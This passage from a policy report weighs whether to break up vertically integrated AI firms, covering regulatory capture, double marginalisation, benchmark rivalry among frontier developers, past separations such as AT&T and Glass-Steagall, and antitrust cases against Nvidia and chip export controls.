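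Proposals by the largest AI companies to oversee themselves make antimonopoly scholars doubt that regulation will work without restructuring. These scholars fear regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to supervise. In their view, private power has to be limited before safety rules can be effective. Khan found that limiting private power was one of the aims of past separations.

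Vipra and Korinek accept much of this objection. They expect a concentrated AI industry to lobby harder because it has more to gain. They note that Google and Microsoft had already pressed the EU to put duties on the businesses using general-purpose models instead of on the companies supplying them. They also warn that compute limits and safety standards can keep new competitors out, whatever the motives of those who propose them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* has 19 authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI, including Sastry. Their affiliation matters because OpenAI could cope with rules that a smaller rival couldn't, but it doesn't make their argument wrong, and the paper lists capture among the dangers of compute governance.

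The cost of compliance is the easier part of the objection to answer. A cost of $20 million a year would be trivial for a developer that spends $10 billion on compute and crippling for one that spends $100 million. But renting 60,000 H100s for 90 days at $3 an hour costs about $390 million, so the smaller developer would fall well below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For this reason, Heim and colleagues expect their proposals to have only a limited effect on competition. This answer fails if better algorithms force regulators to lower the threshold until it covers small companies too.

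Influence over the content of the rules is harder to prevent. An agency that gets its records from three cloud companies will depend on their engineers to explain the records, and may hire from the same companies. It may also come to prefer supervising only three firms and be slow to welcome a fourth.

Separation could help a little here. A cloud company with no model of its own would have less reason to oppose strict tests for models, and might give officials a second opinion when developers said a test was impossible. But both companies would still be very rich, and small firms can also capture a regulator by lobbying through a trade association.

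Barnett lists the influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers that influence reversible, but thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. If he is right, it would be a mistake to delay oversight until Congress restructures the industry. Congress could still limit the damage from regulatory capture by starting with duties that leave officials little discretion, such as reporting every large sale of advanced chips.

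## The case against restructuring the industry

Market liberals worry about regulatory capture as much as antimonopoly scholars do, but they conclude that officials should make fewer decisions. Many economists who aren't market liberals also oppose restructuring, because they think that integrated companies often serve customers better than separate ones would and that AI developers already compete hard.

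### Two margins instead of one

Economists' standard argument against separating a supplier from its customer is double marginalisation. If one company sells an input to another and neither faces much competition, each adds its own margin, and the final customer pays more than a single integrated company would charge.

Suppose a model needs $2 of compute to do a task and has no other costs. At $10 nobody buys the task, and each dollar off the price adds a million sales a day. A company that owns both the cloud and the model earns the most by charging $6. It sells 4 million tasks a day at a profit of $4 each, for a total of $16 million. At $5 or $7 it would earn $15 million.

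If the company is split in two, the cloud company first sets a price for the compute, and its most profitable choice is $6. The developer pays that $6 and adds its own margin. Its most profitable price is $8, which brings in 2 million sales and $4 million of profit, while the cloud company earns $8 million. Customers pay $2 more per task, and the two companies together earn $4 million a day less than the integrated one did, because each sets its margin without considering the sales the other loses as a result.

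| Market | Price of compute | Price of a task | Tasks a day | Profit a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated company | $2 (at cost) | $6 | 4m | $16m |
| One cloud, one developer | $6 | $8 | 2m | $8m cloud, $4m developer |
| One cloud, competing developers | $6 | $6 | 4m | $16m cloud |
| Competing clouds, one developer | $2 | $6 | 4m | $16m developer |
| Competing clouds and developers | $2 | $2 | 8m | $0 |

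The extra margin appears only when both layers lack competition. A regulator could also remove it by capping the price of compute at $2, so Narechania and Sitaraman could meet this objection by combining separation with rate regulation. The companies could also fix the problem themselves. If the developer paid a flat $10 million a day and got its compute at cost, it would charge $6 again, and both companies would earn more than they did with two margins. Long-term compute contracts work a little like this, since a developer that has committed to pay for 100,000 chips saves nothing by leaving them idle.

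Courts take seriously the argument that combining a supplier with its customer can lower prices by removing one of their two markups. When the US government tried to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner in 2018, the government's own expert accepted that this effect would save AT&T's customers about $352 million a year. He expected higher prices for other companies' customers to outweigh the saving, but the judge wasn't persuaded and allowed the merger.

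That saving went to the integrated company's own customers, and the same would be true in AI. Splitting Google could add a margin to the cost of running Gemini, but Anthropic, which rents computing from Google, presumably pays that margin already.

### Designing the chip and the model together

Google's TPU shows what integration can achieve. In 2013 the company calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need to double the computing capacity of its data centres. Its engineers designed a chip and had it running in 15 months. The chip had a grid of 65,536 small multipliers that passed results directly to their neighbours. This reduced trips to memory, which use far more energy than the arithmetic. In 2017 the engineers reported that the chip ran Google's models 15 to 30 times faster than the ordinary processors and graphics chips of its day.

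Because Google builds both chips and models, it can adjust a model to suit the hardware. It was also its own guaranteed customer, so it could spend money on developing chips without first persuading an outsider to buy them. It also avoids paying Nvidia's margin, which at 75% means that a chip Nvidia sells for $30,000 costs about $7,500 to make. Google still has to pay Broadcom and TSMC, but it probably keeps much of the difference.

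The technical lead has shrunk, however. In 2023 Google's engineers reported that their fourth-generation TPU was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's A100. The gap had narrowed because Nvidia had added circuits for the same kind of arithmetic, which it did without owning a frontier developer. Anthropic trains on TPUs without owning Google, and OpenAI is designing its chip with Broadcom under contract. Companies can evidently get some of the benefits of joint design without merging.

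Economists would reply that such contracts are risky. Once a chip company has spent billions on a chip that suits only one developer, the developer can demand a lower price because nobody else wants the chip. This is called the hold-up problem, and it makes companies reluctant to invest. It looks less serious for a chip that several developers now use, such as the TPU, than for one built around a single model.

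Under Narechania and Sitaraman's version of separation, Google could keep its TPUs and data centres together, but the chip designers would no longer work for the same company as the Gemini team. They would have to learn that team's plans the way they learn any customer's.

### Rivalry among frontier models

As late as July 2026, SemiAnalysis described OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly, with Google in fifth place. Three months later, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, released a new version of its index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first. Google took first place the next day (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic regained it in November with a much more expensive model (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

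| Model | Developer | Result published | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 27 | 58 | $10.04 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 28 | 59 | $7.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November | 65 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 17 | 57 | about $0.94 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | November 18 | 61 | $6.44 |

The cheapest model in the table is probably the best evidence of competition. In early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times the token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the two had the same score on the index at the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which suggests that OpenAI had some power over its prices. But eleven weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra for about 15%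 of the cost per task. OpenAI also priced Astra's successor 20% lower. Google undercut Anthropic's prices when it opened Carbon to the public, according to Franzen's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (2026).

The price of a given level of performance is falling fast, but the best performance isn't getting cheaper. The top model's cost per task rose from $7.76 in late October to $26.54 in November.

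Newer competitors are doing well on some tests. In October, five companies each led at least one of the nine tests, including Meta and Moonshot, a Chinese company founded in 2023, which led one each. But Moonshot's best model scored only 46 overall, and the best models with publicly downloadable weights scored 32. The leader also depends on who designs the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

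On this evidence, no company has a secure lead, although only three are regularly near the top. (Whether such rivalry makes developers more careless is a separate question.)

### Whether the competition reaches chips and cloud

Competition among developers does less for customers if one company controls the compute. In the double-marginalisation example, it lowers the price of a task from $8 to $6, which is what an integrated monopoly would charge, and the cloud company takes all $16 million of profit. The price falls to $2 only if cloud companies compete too. Nvidia's 75% margin suggests that something similar is happening in AI, and that chip designers collect much of the profit that developers lose by competing.

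Expensive compute also affects quality, because a developer can get better answers by running a model for longer. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. A developer that pays twice as much as its rival for compute has to charge more for the highest setting or accept a lower margin.

Opponents of restructuring can fairly point out that Anthropic has led the index while renting compute from Google, one of its main rivals. If integrated companies were shutting out their competitors, Anthropic would be a likely victim. High margins also attract competition. Roughly 150 companies are designing rival chips, and TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter, which suggests that Nvidia's margins will eventually fall. But most of those designs will compete for the same capacity at TSMC, so customers may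 have to wait a long time for lower prices.

Open-weight models don't solve this problem either. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that a dominant company can give software away to strengthen its position, as Google did with Android. Nvidia has a similar reason to publish its Nemotron models, since everyone who runs one needs chips.

### Charters and licences

Another objection is that rules meant to restrain the leading developers will protect them. In Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026), the conservative writer Dmitri Bolt notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supported slowing development of the most advanced models. Their companies already have the lawyers, data centres and political access to cope with outside audits and federal approvals. Bolt expects smaller competitors to struggle, leaving today's leaders as "permanently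 protected incumbents". *Democrats pivot on AI*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, likewise warns that heavy rules on designing or deploying models could stifle start-ups.

A law can use a compute threshold to spare small developers most of the paperwork, but sparing them the wait for a permit is harder. A start-up that spends $50 million a month and needs six months to get a charter will have spent $300 million before its first sale. An established developer can keep selling its current model while it waits for approval of the next. The wait can also be long compared with the life of a model. Google released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), so a two-month review of the first would have ended after Google had released the fourth.

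Economists often cite airline regulation as a warning. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry to the American industry from 1938 to 1978 and licensed no new major airlines in that time.

This objection is strong against a system like Jayapal's, in which a newcomer would need a federal charter to do business. It is weaker against separation and equal-access duties, because neither requires a start-up to get permission before it opens, and an equal-access duty could help it buy chips. Established developers might not welcome Jayapal's charter either, since OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up their plans to own data centres. Congress could reduce the harm to newcomers by making approval automatic if officials failed to decide on an application within, say, 60 days, but a dangerous developer could then get a charter because an office was short of staff.

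Narechania and Sitaraman mention the possibility of licensing everyone who uses a cloud or a model, but acknowledge that the compliance work could keep newcomers out.

Reason Foundation also criticises utility regulation itself. Data centres could ease the strain on the electricity grid by moving some work to times of low demand, but regulated electricity markets give them little reason to do so. A fixed rent for AI chips could cause the same problem, because nobody would save money by delaying a job that could wait. A regulator could allow higher prices at busy times, as some electricity tariffs do, but it would have to estimate demand in a market that changes every few months.

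### Lines that keep moving

Critics of regulation also doubt that officials can tell where one layer of the AI stack ends and the next begins. In October, Microsoft's GitHub released Copilot Fusion, a programming tool that divides work between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. According to Artificial Analysis, it scored 2 points below Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding index at half the cost. A regulator could call Fusion an application because Microsoft didn't train the models it uses, but a customer choosing between Fusion and Claude might see them as competing models.

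Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the layers are stable enough to regulate, but this is more convincing for some boundaries than for others. A data centre has an address and a power connection, so officials can usually tell who owns it and who rents space in it. The boundary between models and applications is much less clear because developers now sell agents that combine the two. A rule separating cloud companies from model developers would therefore probably remain workable for longer than the AI Now Institute's ban on model companies entering "other AI markets".

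Some opponents of restructuring would rely on ordinary antitrust law instead, but it may not stop a supplier from squeezing its rivals' profits. In 2009 the US Supreme Court rejected a complaint from internet providers that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own service cheaply. The Court reasoned that because AT&T had no antitrust duty to supply them, it had no duty to leave them a profit. Google could probably defend a squeeze on Anthropic in the same way. But the Court had also warned in 2004 that forcing a company to share the source of its advantage may discourage it and its rivals from investing. A company might hesitate to spend $50 billion on a data centre if it expected a regulator to decide who could use it and at what price.

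Part of the disagreement is about which mistake would be harder to correct. Frank Easterbrook, an American judge and antitrust scholar, argued in 1984 that a monopoly's high prices eventually attract competitors, whereas a court that wrongly forbids a useful practice may end its benefits permanently. Narechania and Sitaraman think waiting is the greater danger. Citing David Collingridge's 1980 work on the control of technology, they argue that by the time a technology's harms are well understood, its owners may be powerful enough to block any rules. Interoperability standards and reporting duties carry less of either risk, because Congress could adopt them now and repeal them later without having to reassemble a company.

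## What past separations and equal-access duties achieved

American and British governments have separated industries before and sometimes let the parts recombine. Khan, Narechania and Sitaraman all draw on these cases. It is usually clear what happened after each separation, but harder to tell how much of it the rule caused, because technology was changing and regulators were often changing other rules too.

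### Coal and the railways

The commodities clause of the Hepburn Act of 1906 barred a railroad from carrying across state lines anything that it had mined or made, that it owned, or in which it had "any interest, direct or indirect". Timber was exempt. Congress was targeting the railroads that dominated the trade in anthracite, a hard coal from Pennsylvania. In 1905 the railroads that the government later sued carried about four-fifths of all anthracite across state lines, and they or their subsidiaries had mined 70 to 75% of what they carried.

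*The Present Status of the Commodities Clause of the Hepburn Act*, a law review note, describes how railroads refused to give independent mines enough cars. The railroads also sold their own coal cheaply and made up the loss on freight. As a result, many independents sold out, leased their mines to a railroad or closed.

In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court read the clause much more narrowly than the government, which thought it forced railroads to give up their mines. Under the ruling, a railroad could carry coal it had mined if it had genuinely sold the coal first. It could also carry coal belonging to a genuine company in which it owned shares. The Court chose this reading because the broader one would have raised serious constitutional questions, and because one house of Congress had voted down an amendment about share ownership.

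The Lackawanna railroad then set up a coal company, sold the shares to its own shareholders and agreed to sell the company all its coal at the mine. The railroad decided how much to deliver, and the coal company couldn't buy from anyone else. The Court struck down that contract in 1915 but didn't object to the two companies having the same shareholders. Representative Jayapal's proposed ban on exclusive bundling deals might cover a similar contract between a cloud company and the model developer it had spun off, but her proposed ban on cross-equity stakes might not stop the two companies from having the same shareholders.

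Enforcement was weak as well. *Carriers, Courts, and the Commodities Clause* (LeDuc, 1965) notes that the railway regulator left enforcement to the Justice Department, although a federal court had said it was mainly the regulator's job. The regulator also refused to hear complaints from private parties. The Lehigh Valley railroad didn't file a plan to separate its coal and rail interests until 1923. In 1936 the Supreme Court let a railroad carry the goods of companies that shared its parent, and a suit to change that rule failed in 1948.

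Too little separation took place under the clause to show how a real separation would have affected the price of coal. Still, the clause shows that a simple rule is easy to get around if it covers ownership of the goods but not of the companies.

### Banks and securities

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 stopped commercial banks from underwriting companies' securities, which means arranging the sale of new shares and bonds to investors. Congress feared a conflict of interest in which a bank that knew a borrower was failing could sell the borrower's bonds to the public and use the money to get its own loan repaid.

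Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, tested whether banks had done this in the 1920s. They matched 121 bonds that commercial banks had underwritten with similar bonds from investment banks, using the credit rating, date, size and maturity. By 1940, 23% of the commercial banks' bonds had defaulted, against 32% of the others, according to a survey of this research by Drucker and Puri (2006), *Banks in Capital Markets*. The gap was widest among risky bonds, where a dishonest bank could most easily have fooled investors. Puri's own work found that the two banks at the centre of the Senate's investigation had much worse records than the rest. (Some researchers who studied bonds from the 1990s found the opposite pattern among the riskier ones.)

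Banks also had a reason to separate underwriting from lending voluntarily. Kroszner and Rajan (1995), in *Organization Structure and Credibility*, found that banks that did so got better prices for the bonds they sold. This worked because suspicious investors could buy something else. A developer that suspects its cloud provider has less choice when compute is scarce.

Glass-Steagall's wider effects are hard to separate from those of the Depression. Companies issued almost no securities between 1932 and 1935, but Kroszner and Strahan point out that the weak economy or new securities laws could also explain this. Over the following decades pension funds, investment funds and venture capital grew, and commercial banks' share of American financial assets fell from 54% in 1929 to 24% in 2004. Kroszner and Strahan think the Act may have encouraged this variety, which gave companies more places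 to raise money. But much of the new activity was beyond the reach of banking regulators.

The repeal is easier to study because it came in steps. From 1987 the Federal Reserve let banks' affiliates earn up to 5% of their revenue from underwriting and similar business. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996, and Congress removed the barrier in 1999. Neuhann and Saidi (2018), in *Do universal banks finance riskier but more productive firms?*, used these steps to show that the combined banks could finance companies that were 14% more volatile, and that those companies' productivity rose by a lasting 3%. Geyfman and Yeager (2009), in *On the Riskiness of Universal Banking*, found that banks doing more investment banking had higher total risk, but not significantly higher risk from market-wide movements.

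Whether repealing Glass-Steagall helped cause the 2008 financial crisis is still disputed. McDonald (2016) quotes the journalist Robert Kuttner, who told Congress that repeal had let "super-banks" re-create the conflicts of the 1920s. But Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks that Glass-Steagall would not have affected. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Less Bank Regulation, More Non-Bank Lending*, suggest a less direct link. They find that repeal helped non-bank lenders enter the market for large corporate loans before the crisis.

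Britain has tried a milder separation called ring-fencing, which since 2019 has required its largest banks to keep retail banking in a separate subsidiary. *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2026) compared banks that had to restructure a lot with banks that had to restructure less. It found that the retail subsidiaries kept the cheap money from ordinary deposits and put more of it into mortgages, which made borrowing cheaper for households. But the big banks also took market share from smaller ones, which moved into riskier mortgages, and large companies got fewer loans. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding stability, enabling growth* finds that ring-fencing supports financial stability but recommends more flexible rules.

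A cloud company that had to give up its models might spend the money this freed up on winning business from smaller clouds.

### The break-up of AT&T

Before 1984, AT&T's Bell System handled more than 85% of American local telephone service and about 85% of long-distance service, and made 82% of the equipment. Rivals complained that it refused to connect their equipment or long-distance calls to its local lines. The Justice Department sued in 1974, and AT&T settled in 1982.

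On January 1, 1984, AT&T's local telephone business became seven independent companies. They had to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines, and they couldn't make equipment or carry long-distance calls themselves. Because separation and the equal-access duty began at the same time, it is hard to say how much each one achieved.

Other equipment makers gained customers quickly. The share of the Bell companies' equipment that came from AT&T's own factories fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of American manufacturers rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

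Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, measured the breakup's effect on patenting. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in patenting in technologies where Bell had held patents with the change over the same period in closely related technologies where it hadn't. Patenting in the two groups had moved together from 1970 until the settlement. Afterwards, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's technologies than the comparison predicted, with a margin of error from 7% to 31%.

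Many people had feared that the AT&T breakup would harm Bell Laboratories, where researchers had invented the transistor. Bell's successors filed 107 fewer patents a year than a statistical comparison group made up of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, a gap equal to 24% of Bell's earlier average. But the government dropped its case against IBM on the day of the AT&T settlement, which may have encouraged IBM to invent more and made Bell's decline look worse than it was. Meanwhile, the number of Bell patents heavily cited by other inventors rose.

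The 19% could still partly reflect the general boom in digital electronics, if that boom favoured Bell's fields over neighbouring fields. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar result, about 15%, for oil technologies after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, which makes a coincidence less likely.

In an earlier case, Bell agreed in 1956 to license its existing patents for free but was not broken up. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that this led to more innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Inside the industry, a rival with a free patent still had to sell to Bell's local companies. The two Bell cases are probably the best evidence that separation can achieve something a milder remedy can't. But free patents are a weaker remedy than equal access, so the comparison doesn't show that an equal-access duty would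 have failed.

### What happened to telephone prices

The evidence on prices is much less favourable to the break-up. Noll (1997), in *A Study of Long-distance Rates*, plotted AT&T's price for a three-minute call from New York to Los Angeles from 1915 to 1993. The price fell at a fairly steady percentage rate for most of that time. It rose in the early 1980s, then fell sharply, and was back on the old trend by 1990. Noll concludes that better technology lowered prices and that neither competition nor the break-up had any real effect. But he had no comparison group, and without the break-up the old trend might have slowed.

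Regulators also lowered access charges, the fees that long-distance companies pay local ones to connect calls. Noll cites a study by William and Lester Taylor, which found that these cuts more than explained the fall in long-distance prices. AT&T's access charges fell by $2.5 billion between 1984 and 1992, but it spent $1.3 billion more on sales and advertising. *Deregulation in the Post-Divestiture Long-Distance Telecommunications Markets* (Bumstein, 1998) gives equal access some of the credit too, and finds that it substantially reduced the long-distance companies' market power. Not everyone benefited equally. *Why Do the Poor and the Less-Educated Pay More for Long-Distance Calls?* finds that basic rates rose from the early 1990s and that the gap between basic and discount rates grew.

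Congress partly reversed the separation in 1996, when it let the local companies apply to re-enter long distance state by state. Hausman, Leonard and Sidak, in *Does Bell Company Entry into Long-Distance Telecommunications Benefit Consumers?*, compared household bills in New York and Texas, where the local companies had re-entered, with bills in Pennsylvania and California, where they hadn't yet. Between late 1999 and late 2000, the average long-distance bill fell by 8 to 11% relative to the comparison states. Hausman and his colleagues attributed the fall to less double marginalisation, which occurs when the local and long-distance companies each add their own markup.

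All three had worked as consultants for the local companies, and the study covers only the first months after re-entry. Its result also isn't a simple case for integration, because a local company could re-enter only after meeting a 14-point checklist for opening its network to rivals, and the rivals' share of local service also grew in New York and Texas.

Keeping companies out of a market can also delay new products. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) didn't let local telephone companies offer voice messaging until 1990, and Brookings (2016) cites an estimate by Hausman that the delay cost $5 billion a year.

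### Sharing the copper lines

The 1996 law also made local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors. In 1999 the FCC added line sharing, which let a rival sell broadband over the high frequencies of a copper line while the telephone company used the low ones for calls. A court rejected the rule in 2002 because the FCC had ignored competition from cable, and the FCC began phasing it out in 2003.

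A 2008 study by Thomas Hazlett and Anil Caliskan compared telephone companies' broadband with that of cable companies, which had never had to share their lines. Telephone broadband grew faster relative to cable once line sharing ended, which fits the argument that companies invest more when they don't have to help their rivals. But the telephone companies had been behind, and equipment was getting better and cheaper, so the end of line sharing may not explain all of the growth. A 2010 review for the FCC by Harvard's Berkman Center reached nearly the opposite conclusion, crediting access duties with better broadband in several other countries. Those countries differed from the United States in many other ways, so neither study is conclusive.

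Britain kept and strengthened its access duty. In 2005 the former state monopoly, BT, promised the regulator, Ofcom, that it would put its local network into a separate division, Openreach. The division had to supply BT's broadband business and its rivals with the same products, at the same prices, through the same ordering system. Rivals were using about 200,000 of BT's lines at the end of 2005 and more than 5 million three years later. Not all of the growth was due to Openreach, because Ofcom had also pushed down the price of renting a line shortly before.

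Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven (2015) compared areas of Britain where rivals had installed their own equipment with areas where they hadn't. The rivals' entry led more households to get broadband in the early years but not later, though it continued to improve the quality of service. Competition from cable improved both broadband take-up and quality.

Openreach also shows that enforcement continues long after the rules are set. In 2017 Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had underpaid the compensation it owed other companies for late installations. That year BT agreed to make Openreach a separate company with its own board, but BT still owns it and collects its profits.

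### How closely AI resembles these cases

| Case | Boundary between layers | Product | Regulator's information | Technical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and railways | Obvious, but easy to evade through shareholdings | Standard | Good on freight rates, little use in enforcement | Slow |
| Banks and securities | Clear at first, blurred by the 1980s | Different for each borrower | Detailed | Slow, then fast |
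| AT&T | Clear for calls, unclear for new services | Nearly standard | Decades of accounts | Fast |
| BT and Openreach | Clear | Nearly standard | Detailed | Moderate |
| AI cloud and models | Clear for data centres, unclear for AI services | Standard for small jobs, custom for large ones | Very little | Very fast |

Openreach worked reasonably well partly because one copper line is much like another. A regulator could write similar equal-access rules for renting a few hundred chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips is more like a construction project, with its own network, cooling and delivery schedule, so a duty to offer every customer the same product would mean less.

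Slow procedures would do more harm in AI than in telephony. The judge who supervised the AT&T settlement had to rely on evidence that dated mainly from 1976, according to Hausman and colleagues. Reviews were supposed to take place every three years, but the first began in 1987 and still wasn't finished in 1993. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing by a factor of 3.3 each year, it would grow about 1,300-fold during a six-year review.

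The strongest reason to expect less from separation in AI is that the bottleneck is weaker. Bell's rivals couldn't reach customers without its local lines, and they had complained for years about being refused access. An AI developer can choose among several large clouds, and there is little evidence so far that any of them has shut out a competing developer. TSMC's factories are a closer match for Bell's local lines, but TSMC already makes chips for other companies and doesn't sell its own designs, so the most important separation in the chip industry came about without a law.

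### Evidence from cloud and chips

Difference-in-differences would work for AI too, if a regulator had the data. When a cloud company launched its own model, the regulator could compare delivery times for rival developers with those for customers that rent the same chips but don't compete with it, such as drug companies. If the average wait rose from 30 days to 80 for the developers and from 30 to 55 for the drug companies, a general chip shortage would explain 25 days of the developers' 50-day increase. The other 25 would need another explanation. Developers might place much larger orders, for example, so the regulator would have to compare orders of similar size.

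Finding the same gap in delivery times at several companies, especially during shortages, would be strong evidence of foreclosure. If the gap then closed at companies that had to log and publish those times, an equal-access duty would probably be enough. If the gap persisted, or gave way to a disadvantage that is harder to measure, such as worse technical support, the case for separation would be much stronger.

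The EU's ban on switching charges, which takes effect in January, offers an easier test. Researchers could then compare how often European and American customers of the same cloud provider switch to another, though the comparison would fail if providers dropped the charges everywhere at once.

Someone also has to measure which benefits of common ownership separation would destroy. Google could give Anthropic and the Gemini team a new TPU on the same day, with the same documentation, and six months later an auditor could measure how much useful computation each got per chip. If Anthropic came within a few percent of Gemini, common ownership would be adding little once the chip existed. If Anthropic were 30% behind, the auditor would have to find out whether Gemini's engineers had helped design the chip, and whether Anthropic's engineers could have done the same under a contract.

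## Antitrust action against Nvidia and control over AI chips

Competition authorities in the United States, France and China have each opened investigations into Nvidia. None is about dangerous AI, but they could affect it because American controls on AI chips work partly through Nvidia, which designs most of these chips.

### The investigations

The US Justice Department's inquiry began under President Biden and is still open. It covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and the way it sells chips, including whether it put pressure on buyers, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Pressure could mean threatening to deliver late to a cloud company that also orders from AMD, a rival chip designer. Nvidia would risk little revenue by making such a threat during a shortage. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait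 sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia risks an antitrust suit over the financing it arranges to help neoclouds buy its chips.

In late 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running models, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives. Because Nvidia didn't buy the company, there was no ordinary merger review. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Reports of the price differ, with Stanciuc giving $20 billion and Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, giving $17 billion. Nvidia says the arrangement supports innovation, and Groq still operates independently, according to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's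 Licensing Deal With Groq*. But losing its founder to Nvidia has presumably made Groq a weaker competitor.

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.9 billion. Reuters reported in October that the Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use it to hurt rivals. *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026) says CNBC separately confirmed an inquiry but not those questions. The department declined to comment on the deal, but added that it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. The statement suggests that the department isn't eager to break up the leading American chip company, but it is weak evidence of what the department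 will do.

The French case may finish first. In July the competition authority said that its investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). French law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual sales. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in one quarter, and 10% of a year's sales at that rate would be about $43 billion, although authorities rarely impose fines near the maximum.

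China's case against Nvidia conflicts most clearly with US chip controls. In 2020 China's market regulator let Nvidia buy Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, but imposed an equal-access duty that required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. In 2022 the United States banned Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. The Chinese regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 and announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken both the merger conditions and China's antimonopoly law. It gave few details, so it isn't clear whether obeying American export controls was part of the alleged offence. The case's current status is also unclear.

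| Case | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's conduct (US) | Nvidia's filings mention regulators' questions about sales, supply and investments | The full scope of the inquiry |
| Groq (US) | The licence and the hiring | That officials suspect an attempt to avoid review |
| Hugging Face (US) | The agreement, which Nvidia expects to complete in the first half of 2027 | The questions officials are asking |
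| France | The authority's statement that it is nearly finished | Nothing firm about the outcome |
| China | The preliminary finding of 2025 | Nothing firm about the outcome |

### Which stage is the chokepoint

American chip controls apply at several stages of the supply chain, and they work at different speeds.

| Stage | Main suppliers | What a control at this stage does | When it takes effect |
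|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Limits which finished chips can go to which countries | At once, for new sales |
| Fabrication | TSMC, then Samsung | Stops a banned company from getting its own designs made | Within months |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Keeps fast memory from a banned chip designer | Once its stocks run out |
| Lithography | ASML | Slows the building of rival factories | Over years |

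ASML has never sold China its most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, but Chinese factories can still buy an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, writes that the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would also ban exports of the most sophisticated of these older machines. Without these machines, a Chinese company can still design a good AI chip, but it has trouble producing millions of them.

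Memory is a bottleneck because an AI chip spends much of its time fetching a model's weights. The fastest kind, high-bandwidth memory, sits in stacks beside the processor, and three companies make nearly all of it. The United States restricted exports of it to China in December 2024. This control is weaker than the one on lithography because Chinese firms are trying to make the memory themselves and can use stockpiles for a while.

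Control at the fabrication stage is vulnerable because it depends on TSMC knowing who its customers are. In 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon that TSMC had made. TSMC had apparently made it for Sophgo, a little-known Chinese designer, without realising that it would reach Huawei. Sophgo denied dealing with Huawei. The Commerce Department then tightened the rules for fabricators. McGuire reports that officials did not fully enforce those rules, and that the department reimposed them in November 2026 to keep Chinese shell companies from making AI chips at TSMC and Samsung.

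An antitrust case against Nvidia would not affect the positions of TSMC, the memory makers or ASML, so it would preserve the important chokepoints for stopping a country from building its own supply of AI chips. But export controls also have to stop people from moving finished chips to prohibited destinations, and for that officials rely on chip designers, server makers and cloud providers.

### Following a chip after its sale

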